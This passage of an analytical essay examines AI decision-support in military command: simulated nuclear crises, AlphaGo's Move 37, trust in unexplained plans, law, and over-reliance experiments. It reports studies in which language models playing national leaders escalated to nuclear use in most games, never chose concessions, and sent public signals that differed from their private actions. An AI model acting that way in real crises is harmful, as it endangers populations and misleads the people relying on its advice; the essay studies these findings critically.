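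Their historical example is Ulysses Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in 1863. Grant left his supply lines and marched deep into enemy territory to attack the city from behind. His subordinate William Sherman expected a disaster, but the plan worked. Hill and Blair think AI will propose plans that seem just as reckless to experienced officers, and that a commander who rejects them may lose to an enemy who doesn't.

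Another argument is speed. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who then led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, told Breaking Defense (2021) that commanders without AI would always be behind, though it would not "turn everybody into a Napoleon".

The optimists are right that unfamiliar advice can be good, but the software's successes come from games with exact rules. Vicksburg is also a biased example, because people remember the reckless plans that worked. Grant's record in real campaigns gave Sherman a reason to follow him, and no software planner yet has such a record.

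A more cautious case for using AI in decisions to resort to force is that software could support human intuition while leaving the decision to people. Political leaders make these decisions with a few senior commanders, who advise them on the enemy's capabilities, the military options and the likely consequences. For a 2022 study, Sjøgren interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers and found that they made key planning decisions by professional judgement, discretion and intuition. Intuition is fast and often good, but bias and exhaustion can distort it.

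Commanders can save time by reducing the number of courses of action that their staff has to develop. A 2023 US Army handbook says that when time is extremely short, a commander can order the staff to develop only one, and that this choice often relies on intuition. Software could compare many possibilities against terrain, weather and available forces before the commander chooses. It could also draw diagrams to help the commander picture how an operation might develop. With the commander's consent, it could monitor their fatigue through sleep, heart rate and reaction times.

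Fatigue monitoring looks the most practical of these because sleep and reaction times are easy to measure, though it has little to do with strategy. Narrowing the options is riskier, since the commander never sees what the software has discarded. Relying on intuition here is also a problem, because people develop good intuition by practicing in one field, where they can fail safely and find out why a plan worked. Decisions to go to war offer almost none of this. Because these decisions are rare, they are unsuitable for reinforcement learning, and a leader's intuition about them is less trustworthy than a battalion commander's intuition about an ambush.

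### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test strategic decisions in simulated crises, but with language models rather than reinforcement-learning planners. Payne summarises two influential studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario, and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. Much better models have since replaced the ones in these studies.

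Payne tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games, with each model playing the leader of a fictional nuclear superpower. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest for resources and a threat to a regime's survival. Twelve of the games had an explicit deadline.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described in words, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

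Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of the 21. The exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself. Each model's results count both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
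| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times through an accident |

The 95 per cent figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. It appears to count every action at or above the level of tactical use, and one of the higher levels is a threat of strategic attack. Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". Even so, the models escalated very far, and they never chose any of the eight options to make concessions, however badly they were losing.

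GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one case out of six and lost all four of its games against other models. In the deadline games, it reached that level every time and won six of eight. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games only about 3 per cent of the time. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effects. He suspects that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human ratings shape a model's answers, made GPT-5.2 restrained until defeat seemed certain, but he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training details.

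The rates do not predict what would happen in a real crisis. Payne gave the models victory conditions and briefed some to play an unpredictable leader, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. No people played the same games, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. A human player who knew that no one would die might also have used nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to nuclear proliferation and arms control.

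A model that plays a leader in a simulation also differs from an adviser because it has to pick one action, which the simulation carries out. An adviser can offer several actions, and the people it advises can reject them all or choose something milder, as the students did in the Army War College exercise on a Chinese cyberattack.

If a model that never chooses concessions, like those in Payne's games, drafted the list of options, leaders in a hurry might never see a compromise. Payne's games don't show that this would happen, because such a model might still list a concession when asked for a full range of options. A reinforcement-learning planner could leave out compromise simply because it can recommend only the actions in its simulator, and a battle simulator usually has orders to move and attack but none to negotiate.

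### Two sides with fast advisers

When both sides have such advisers, faster planning can leave less time for diplomacy. Suppose a border clash would take six more moves to become a missile war, and each side's staff needs 12 hours to plan each reply. Diplomats would have three days to stop it, or six hours if software cut the planning time to one hour. A mediator who needs a day to carry an offer and return with an answer could complete three exchanges in three days but none in six hours.

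This can happen even if neither side wants a war. If each side fears that the other will strike first, waiting seems dangerous, especially against a faster enemy. Accidents also become harder to explain. A commander might need two hours to discover that a missile launch was a mistake, and by then the other side's software would have recommended a response and its leaders might have approved it.

Governments could also deliberately give up some control over their forces to make their threats more credible. Payne cites work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less power to stop them from being carried out.

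Faster planning can leave more time for diplomacy instead of leading to faster action. If a staff gets its options in one hour instead of 12, diplomats can have the other 11 hours. Leaders may also feel less pressure to strike early if they know they can respond quickly later. Whether leaders use the saved time this way depends on them and on how they expect the enemy to use any time it saves.

The evidence on whether AI speeds up decisions is thin and mixed. Suchman's *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2022) quotes a US government commission's warning that AI will shorten decisions "from minutes to seconds", but this is only a prediction. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which AI advice slowed leaders down because they stopped to question its logic. Goldfarb and Lindsay also doubt that AI will generally speed up war and escalation.

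Threats between two models often failed in Payne's games, where the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. But the games had turns instead of a clock, so they can't show whether faster advice leaves less time for diplomacy. Researchers could test that by giving human leaders the same crisis with fast and slow advisers and the same channel for negotiation. The effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 suggests that time pressure could also make the advice itself more aggressive.

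Rival governments could preserve some time for decisions by agreeing on a minimum delay before certain steps, such as striking each other's early-warning radars. Each would need a way to check that the other was complying, which is difficult when the speed comes from software that neither will let the other inspect.

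## Whether to follow a recommendation the staff cannot explain

Optimists about machine strategy often cite a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo made in March 2016, during a five-game match of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The move, in the second game, looked like a mistake to nearly every expert watching, but AlphaGo won the game. A commander whose decision-support system recommends something equally strange has to decide whether to act on it, perhaps without being able to find out the reasons for it.

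### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones, and each tries to surround more of the board. On move 37 AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players call this a shoulder hit and normally make it closer to the edge. On the fifth line, it gives the player influence over the centre but lets the opponent take a wide strip of territory, which professionals considered a bad trade.

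A viewer recalls in *What was so great about Move 37* that the commentator Michael Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. The experts could not fully explain their judgement either. Simpson quotes Fan Hui, the European champion and a judge at the match, as saying, "It's just bad; we don't know why".

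Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, a figure estimated by a program. AlphaGo contained a network that imitated human experts' preferences among moves, as a member of its team explains in Haikara's *Behind scenes Google DeepMind challenge match AlphaGo versus Lee Se-dol*. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that the move was at the edge of AlphaGo's search, and that AlphaGo had ranked it first after looking ahead.

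The usual account is that the move decided the game, but some experts are less sure. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game, when Lee played "a few slack moves". A Korean commentator quoted in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) blamed Lee's mistakes in overtime.

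Judging by later Go programs, Move 37 was a good move that experts wrongly dismissed, but it probably did not win the game by itself. KataGo's main developer says in *What was so great about Move 37* that stronger programs barely change their evaluation of the game after the move, and that AlphaGo had other moves about as good. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one exchange of stones first and then played the same move.

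Two games later AlphaGo made a strange move that really was bad. It was replying to Lee's move 78, which Google also rated at 1 in 10,000, and it still put its own chance of winning at about 70 per cent. The estimate collapsed only at move 87, according to NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016). Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* recounts that commentators had wondered all week whether AlphaGo's odd moves were mistakes. An officer watching the program's confidence during those eight moves would have had no warning that this one was.

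### Unpredictable brilliance

Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the term "unpredictable brilliance" for a choice that works very well although human experts would have rejected it. He expects planning software to produce such choices. In his example, the software sends a tank into a town, where commanders would normally send infantry because enemy soldiers can ambush tanks from buildings. The software may have calculated that the town is almost certainly empty and that only a tank can reach the far side before the enemy finishes fortifying a bridge, but the commander may see only the instruction to send the tank.

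Simpson argues that the largest military advantage may come from plans the staff cannot explain. The enemy's officers can anticipate a plan that any competent officer would write, but a sound plan that they would never consider can catch them in the wrong place.

Simpson gives an example from simulated air combat, in which software beat a human pilot 5–0. The software often attacked head-on with its gun, a tactic that pilots avoid because the aircraft may collide and that air forces forbid in training. The tactic may be brilliant, or it may work only when nobody can die. Simpson notes that the result may not carry over to real fights.

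He then argues that a commander cannot judge a surprising plan on its merits, because it contradicts the principles she would use to judge it. She can rely only on the system's general record. Following the plan moves risk from some soldiers to others, and responsibility for the result moves from her to the people who approved the system. Finally, he argues that she has a duty to follow the system's plans if her armed force knows that they do better.

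### What a track record can show

Suppose 4 per cent of a planner's recommendations are brilliant, 2 per cent are serious errors, and the rest are sensible plans that the staff might have written themselves. If brilliant plans and errors look equally strange, four of every six strange recommendations are brilliant, or 67 per cent. If the enemy then changes its jamming and errors rise to 10 per cent, only four of every 14 are brilliant, or 29 per cent.

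Suppose also that a brilliant plan saves 100 casualties compared with the staff's own plan, and an error costs 150 more.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are not errors | 98% | 90% |
| Strange recommendations that are brilliant | 67% | 29% |
| Average effect of following a strange one | 17 casualties saved | 79 extra casualties |

The general record that Simpson's commander relies on still looks respectable at 90 per cent, even though following strange recommendations has become unwise. She needs a separate record for those, and it will be short, because before the change only about six in 100 recommendations would be strange.

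The staff can get a warning before the results are known by counting strange recommendations. In this example, these rise from 6 to 14 per cent of recommendations. If the staff raise an alarm whenever 11 or more in a hundred are strange, they will catch the rise about 84 per cent of the time, and they will raise a false alarm about 4 per cent of the time when the rate is still 6 per cent. This method won't detect errors that look ordinary, and the alarm would also go off if strange recommendations rose because the planner had improved.

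The planner's record comes mostly from exercises, where the enemy is a script or a team of friendly officers. Simpson accepts that no professional force would deploy an untested system and that a commander will have trained with hers many times. But he doubts that this is enough to settle whether she should trust it, because a planner's usefulness depends on how well it predicts the enemy, and a force meets its actual enemy only on operations. The enemy then adapts, so the commander has to keep reassessing whether to trust the planner throughout the campaign.

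His doubt is well founded. The Excalibur shell's record in Ukraine, for example, was good only until Russian forces adapted their jamming. Retraining the planner to keep up with such changes also produces a new version that has not passed the original tests. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* makes a similar point about weapons that keep learning after deployment, and adds that an enemy can distort the data they learn from.

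Exercises are better at ruling a planner out than at showing that it is reliable. If a group of majors playing the enemy can beat a planner after a week's study, a real enemy probably can too. If they can't, the planner has passed a useful test, but a real enemy has more time, more people and a stronger reason to find its weakness.

### Who carries the extra risk

Suppose two companies of 100 soldiers each attack a hill, and under the staff's plan every soldier has a 4 per cent chance of dying. The expected toll is eight deaths. The planner proposes a different attack, in which the chance is 1 per cent in one company and 5 per cent in the other. The expected toll falls to six, but the second company is in more danger than under the staff's plan.

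Commanders impose this kind of unequal risk whenever they leave a rearguard, so the objection is not specific to machines. The difficulty is that the second company takes its extra risk because of an estimate that no officer could check. If the planner is wrong about the first company's route, the total may rise instead of falling.

If a policy is rewarded only for low total casualties, its reward also doesn't depend on how the danger is shared, so it may put the same type of unit in front every time. Staff can catch this without understanding the plan by comparing each unit's expected losses under it with those under their own plan. They should make the same comparison for civilians. Simpson holds that an autonomous weapon must not make friendly soldiers safer by putting civilians in more danger, and the same rule seems to apply to a plan.

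### A duty to comply?

Simpson supports the duty by comparing commanders with doctors. A patient may refuse a treatment that nobody can explain, even if it works better, because the patient bears the consequences. But when a commander refuses a better plan because nobody can explain it, the consequences fall on her soldiers. They agreed when they enlisted to face only as much danger as the campaign requires, so in his view she may not risk more of their lives to have a plan that someone can explain.

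The argument is strong if fair trials against skilled, adapting opponents have shown that a planner's strange plans beat the staff's. A commander who then ignored them out of pride would be wasting lives. No public trial of a reinforcement-learning planner comes close to showing that such plans are better. Simpson acknowledges that exercises can't fully show it either, so a commander's duty to follow them would seldom be clear at the start of a war, when the planner has no record against that enemy.

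Simpson also treats an explanation as one of the "softer" values that a commander has to give up for better results. Patients in medicine may want an explanation for its own sake, but a commander and her staff mainly want reasons because they help catch errors, and catching errors saves lives. In the worked example, a commander who followed every strange plan after the jamming changed would lose an average of 79 more soldiers each time, so her duty of care would require her to ask questions.

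"Better" must also mean better at what the commander is responsible for. If a planning system's reward omits the effect on a town's power station, the system can outperform the staff in every trial scored by that reward and still give advice she should reject.

### Building command around unexplained advice

Hill and Blair go further than Simpson in accepting unexplained advice. They argue that the more creative a machine's plan is, the harder it will be to understand, and that explanations won't help much. A program can produce a comforting story that has little connection to how it chose the plan, which they compare to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. Officers fighting a fast war would have no time to distinguish a true account from a false one.

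Hill and Blair borrow their alternative from artillery practice. Gun crews fire only when two independent calculations of the aim agree within a set tolerance. Similarly, several independently developed AI systems would work on the same problem and pass a plan to the commander when their answers agreed. If the answers differed, a human would investigate why, much as gunners use the first shell's miss to correct the next shot.

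Evidence from Go gives some support for checking one program's recommendation with another. AlphaGo and KataGo, built by different developers, nearly agreed on move 37. The ring attack on KataGo rarely worked at first against a program with a different type of network, so a second program might have caught many of KataGo's blunders.

But both Go programs learned from the exact rules of the game, whereas two planners trained in the same faulty combat simulator could agree on a plan that depends on the fault. Most forces would struggle to pay for several truly independent simulators. Requiring agreement would also reject some of the brilliant plans that Hill and Blair want, because only one system may find them. And a commander who marches an army away from its supply lines may not be able to try again, as gunners can after seeing where a shell lands.

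Knowing the reasons for a plan helps staff in ways that agreement between machines can't. A staff officer who learns that a plan depends on a town being empty can send someone to check. Junior officers need to know what an attack is for so that they can change it when a bridge turns out to be down; otherwise they can only carry on or stop.

Some good plans may still have no explanation short enough to use. KataGo's developer thinks this is probably true of move 37. The move depended on a general sense of which positions would turn out well 50 to 100 moves later. Professional Go players have since developed some of that sense by practising with Go programs, mostly without putting it into words. Officers could spend peacetime playing against a planner, so that fewer of its good plans look strange in wartime. If its simulator was wrong, they would also pick up bad habits from it.

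### Checks between obeying and refusing

A commander who receives a strange plan can look for a check that brilliant plans usually pass and errors usually fail, instead of following the plan blindly or throwing it away. The invented figures below start from the changed battlefield, where a strange plan is brilliant 29 per cent of the time.

| Check | Brilliant plans that pass | Errors that pass | Chance that a plan is brilliant once it passes |
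|---|---|---|---|
| The system gives a fluent explanation | 90% | 90% | 29% |
| A second planner from the same simulator agrees | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| A small force tries the plan and succeeds | 80% | 30% | 52% |
| A drone confirms the plan's key assumption | 90% | 20% | 64% |
| A planner built on separate data and a separate simulator agrees | 50% | 5% | 80% |

If a brilliant plan would prevent 100 casualties and a mistaken one would cause 150 more, a plan is worth following only if it is more than 60 per cent likely to be brilliant. The drone and the separately built planner are good enough to meet that threshold, but the small force alone is not. A fluent explanation from the system doesn't make a plan more likely to be brilliant, because its explanations of errors are just as fluent.

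To find the key assumption, the staff can ask what would reverse the advice. In Simpson's tank example, suppose the tank succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the town is empty and 20 per cent if enemy infantry are hiding there, while the usual infantry attack succeeds 65 per cent of the time in either case. The tank is the better choice if the chance of hidden infantry is below about 36 per cent. The commander still may not know how the policy chose the tank, but she can now send a patrol to check for infantry. This method works less well when a plan depends on many small advantages at once, as move 37 seems to have done, or on something missing from the simulator.

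Trying the plan with a small force gives evidence from the real enemy, which no simulator can provide. But it may also reveal the plan, and much of a strange plan's value lies in surprise. Some plans, such as Grant's march on Vicksburg, can't be tried on a small scale.

Another rule is to follow unexplained advice only when the possible loss is small. On the changed battlefield, a brilliant plan that prevents 100 casualties is worth the gamble only if an error would cause fewer than 40. The limit on losses has to come from something other than the planner's estimate. If nothing else depends on a platoon of 35 soldiers, a plan that commits only that platoon can't cause more than 35 casualties, whatever the simulator predicts. Following this rule means giving up the largest gains, since the plans that could win a campaign usually put a lot at risk.

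### What the law requires of the commander

The law of armed conflict makes commanders responsible for limiting civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use. Lyngaas reports that the law otherwise sets no explicit limits on where armed forces can use AI in the process that leads to a strike.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts duties of this kind. A commander can hardly weigh civilian harm against military advantage if she doesn't know what advantage a strike is supposed to bring. Existing law therefore gives her a reason to reject a recommended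 attack that endangers civilians if the staff cannot tell her its purpose. It provides much less guidance on plans that endanger only her own soldiers.

Courts judge commanders on what they knew or should have known at the time. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of wanton destruction in northern Norway because he had honestly but mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him there. The tribunal convicted him on other charges. Gary Corn, the former Pentagon lawyer, applied a similar standard to the strike on the school in Minab, telling Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved. A system's good record in similar conditions would help a commander show that her reliance on it was reasonable, but ignoring a warning about old data would count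 against her.

Simpson argues that a commander who uses an approved system as instructed should get neither the blame for a bad result nor the credit for a good one. He imagines an operator who has to hold down a button while a ship's gun engages 1,000 drones in five seconds. She formally approves every shot but has no time to judge any of them, and he thinks it would be exploitative for the navy to blame her.

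That argument is convincing when a commander has five seconds to decide, but a commander choosing a course of action usually has hours. The Pentagon's stated position is also different. An official told Lyngaas that the people who operate an AI tool and their superiors, not the software, are responsible for using it lawfully. The two views are partly compatible, since the people who approve a planning system can be at fault for a bad test, and the commander can be at fault for using the system where it was never tested. Even Simpson expects the commander to confirm that the situation suits the system, which is often the hardest thing to know.

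The bodies that approve these systems must also be able to carry the responsibility given to them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Officials on four said their system's requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI, which are set out in a memo rather than a binding instruction. The office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but a commander shouldn't assume that somebody else is checking whether her planner still works.

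The best-known US rules on military AI mostly don't apply to planning software. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Software that recommends moving a reserve does not attack anything, and a person decides what happens next. The directive can cover software that finds or ranks targets as part of a weapon, which is one reason the boundary is hard to draw in systems that link planning to strikes.

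The directive requires the weapons it covers to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), commanders who authorise or direct such weapons must use them with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. International rules are no clearer, as states have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

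The directive may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That definition would cover more targeting tools, but probably still not a planner that only proposes which route a brigade should take.

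A Pentagon instruction on software shows what a rule for AI planners might look like. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, since 8 September 2026 the instruction has treated AI-written code as "unverified input" and required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. Developers must also record which models and versions they used. The equivalent record for a course of action would name the planner's version, the assumption that the staff checked, and the officer who accepted the plan without knowing the reasons for it.

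## Over-reliance: causes, evidence and safeguards

A rule that an officer must review every plan achieves little if the officer accepts them all. Over-reliance means following a system's advice more often than its accuracy in the case at hand justifies. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead staff to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). An error of omission might be leaving a ford unguarded because the screen shows nothing there.

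Staff can follow a system often without over-relying on it. Suppose a planning system picks the better of two routes 90 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions and 55 per cent of the time when the enemy is jamming communications. Without the system, staff pick the better route 75 per cent of the time in either case, and one decision in five involves jamming. Staff who always follow the system will be right 83 per cent of the time, and staff who never follow it 75 per cent. Staff who follow it except under jamming will be right 87 per cent of the time, so their trust is justified.

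Algorithm aversion is the rejection of an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. In this example, officers who never follow the planner make fewer correct decisions than officers who always follow it, so a safeguard that makes officers suspicious of all advice could do more harm than over-reliance does.

### How staffs come to rely on a system too much

People check advice less when it arrives quickly. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders assume that the machine has already vetted its answer and move on. Sometimes there is no time to check. If a headquarters receives 20 recommendations an hour and its only reviewing officer needs ten minutes for each, 14 an hour will go unchecked or have to wait.

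*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. This account gives the model a larger role than CBS News's source described. The total averages one target every 86 seconds, but many officers were working at once, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep such decisions under control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

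A good record on easy problems can also mislead officers about hard ones. Suppose a system is right 98 per cent of the time on easy problems and 60 per cent on hard ones, and one problem in 20 is hard. Its overall record is 96 per cent, and an officer who applies that figure to a hard problem will trust the system far too much. Checking also seems pointless when it rarely finds an error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

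False precision makes weak advice look strong. A planning system that gives a 73.4 per cent chance of success after 1,000 simulated battles sounds more careful than an officer who says "probably". But sampling error alone is nearly three percentage points either way, and a mistake in the simulator could shift the figure by 20 points. Gallitelli warns against relying too much on such numbers. Kane and Chaudhry point out that language-model advisers can have a similar effect by writing fluently and giving exact coordinates. CSET adds that these models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

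Responsibility for checking a plan can be shared so widely that nobody checks it properly. Suppose three officers review a plan independently, and each has a 50 per cent chance of spotting a serious error. The chance that at least one spots it is 88 per cent. If each officer only skims the plan because they assume the other two are reading carefully, the individual chance might fall to 10 per cent and the combined chance to 27 per cent.

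Career concerns may add to the pressure to accept a system's advice. In the speculative essay *The New Unequal Dialogue*, Echevarria (2020) imagines armed forces censuring commanders who ignored the official analytics before a defeat and dismissing those who didn't know when to override them. A commander who thinks censure is more likely than dismissal has a reason to follow advice she doubts. Simpson's view that a commander who follows an approved system shouldn't be blamed for a bad result would strengthen that reason, even if it is fair to her.

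Staff can also over-rely on a system while examining every plan it offers. If it offers three ways to attack, they may spend an hour comparing them and never consider waiting. Rejecting two of the three plans looks like healthy scepticism, but the staff will still have discussed only the system's options. The War College team that adopted Donovan's flawed plan had a related problem that Wilcox and Metcalf call anchoring, in which a first suggestion limits the ideas people consider afterwards.

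### What the experiments measured

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on AI advice in security decisions. The participants were 9,000 civilian adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's.

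After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, whether this adviser had been thoroughly tested or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

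Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. They see this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

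But changing an answer is not always over-reliance. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested system. The curve is therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who over-relies on it. The task also resembles the work of a junior air-defence operator, as Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge, and has little in common with planning an operation.

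In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, apart from the practice scores.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
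| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, while that description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps. However, the civilians took the test in 2022, before AI tools became so common, and people who choose West Point may differ from other students in ways the survey didn't measure.

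Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it is much more common than automation bias. This conclusion looks doubtful. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds. Cadets should have received AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them, in only about 524 easier rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9). The 44 per cent therefore seems to include many cadets whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch.

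*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments in which researchers tested a detailed replica of an AI system used to choose military targets with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the soldiers showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and explaining the AI's advice reduced the aversion.

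This is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers accept whatever a machine proposes. It comes from a realistic military task, though choosing a target is a narrower decision than choosing a course of action. Some of what looks like aversion may be a moral judgement, because a soldier can believe the software is right about a target and still think that destroying it isn't worth the civilian deaths. Explanations reduced aversion, but that helps only if people accept more good advice without also accepting more bad advice.

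In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about their trust in AI for strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left people some control and came under international oversight. Lushenko concludes that officers don't defer to machines uncritically. But the survey measured what officers said about hypothetical systems, and an officer who gives careful answers in a survey may still accept bad advice when tired and busy.

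Wilcox and Metcalf's wargames came closest to the conditions of command, because participants had to plan an operation or propose a national response. The wargames involved few people and had no controlled comparison, so they show that over-reliance can happen in a staff but not how often it does.

The aircraft experiments may underestimate over-reliance because every participant had to give an answer before seeing the advice, whereas busy staff may consult the system first. The experiments also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to act when the system gave no advice.

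### Why adding a person may not improve the result

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to The Living Library. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two would have done alone. But they usually did better than people without AI, according to Design Meets AI's *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox*.

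A simple case shows how both results can be true. Suppose software is right 90 per cent of the time and an officer 70 per cent. If she replaces the software's answer with her own in a random fifth of cases, the combination will be right 86 per cent of the time. That is better than the officer alone but worse than the software alone, because she can't tell which answers need correcting. Here she relies on the software too little, so the average shortfall in the experiments is not by itself evidence of over-reliance.

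MIT Sloan (2024) reports that combinations of people and AI often fell short in decision-making tasks but showed promise in creative ones. This might favour using an adviser to draft unusual plans rather than to choose between them. Combinations were also more likely to succeed where people alone outperformed the AI alone. However, the experiments covered many fields besides the military and used older systems, so commanders shouldn't apply the averages directly to a new planner.

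### The Patriot cases

Two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in friendly aircraft in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn write that failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friends from enemies were partly to blame. Their sources include a British Ministry of Defence accident summary on one of the aircraft, a Royal Air Force Tornado. They describe a "complicated cascade" of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The organisation's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it easier for the error to lead to a launch.

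Automation therefore contributed to the deaths, and the organisation relied on it too much. It is less clear that the operators showed automation bias as the experiments measure it, which would require them to have accepted the machine's answer despite good evidence that an aircraft was friendly. An operator following a procedure under time pressure may have no such evidence, and changing the procedure would then help more than telling operators to be more sceptical.

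Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if soldiers follow army procedures that place more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote those procedures. They apply this reasoning to Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected combatants in Gaza. They cite a Washington Post report to argue that early claims that operators had only seconds to approve a strike were probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

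In 1988, the crew of the US warship Vincennes made the opposite error when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Time pressure can evidently produce either kind of error, so letting a crew make the final decision doesn't make that decision safe.

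### Lost skills and smaller staffs

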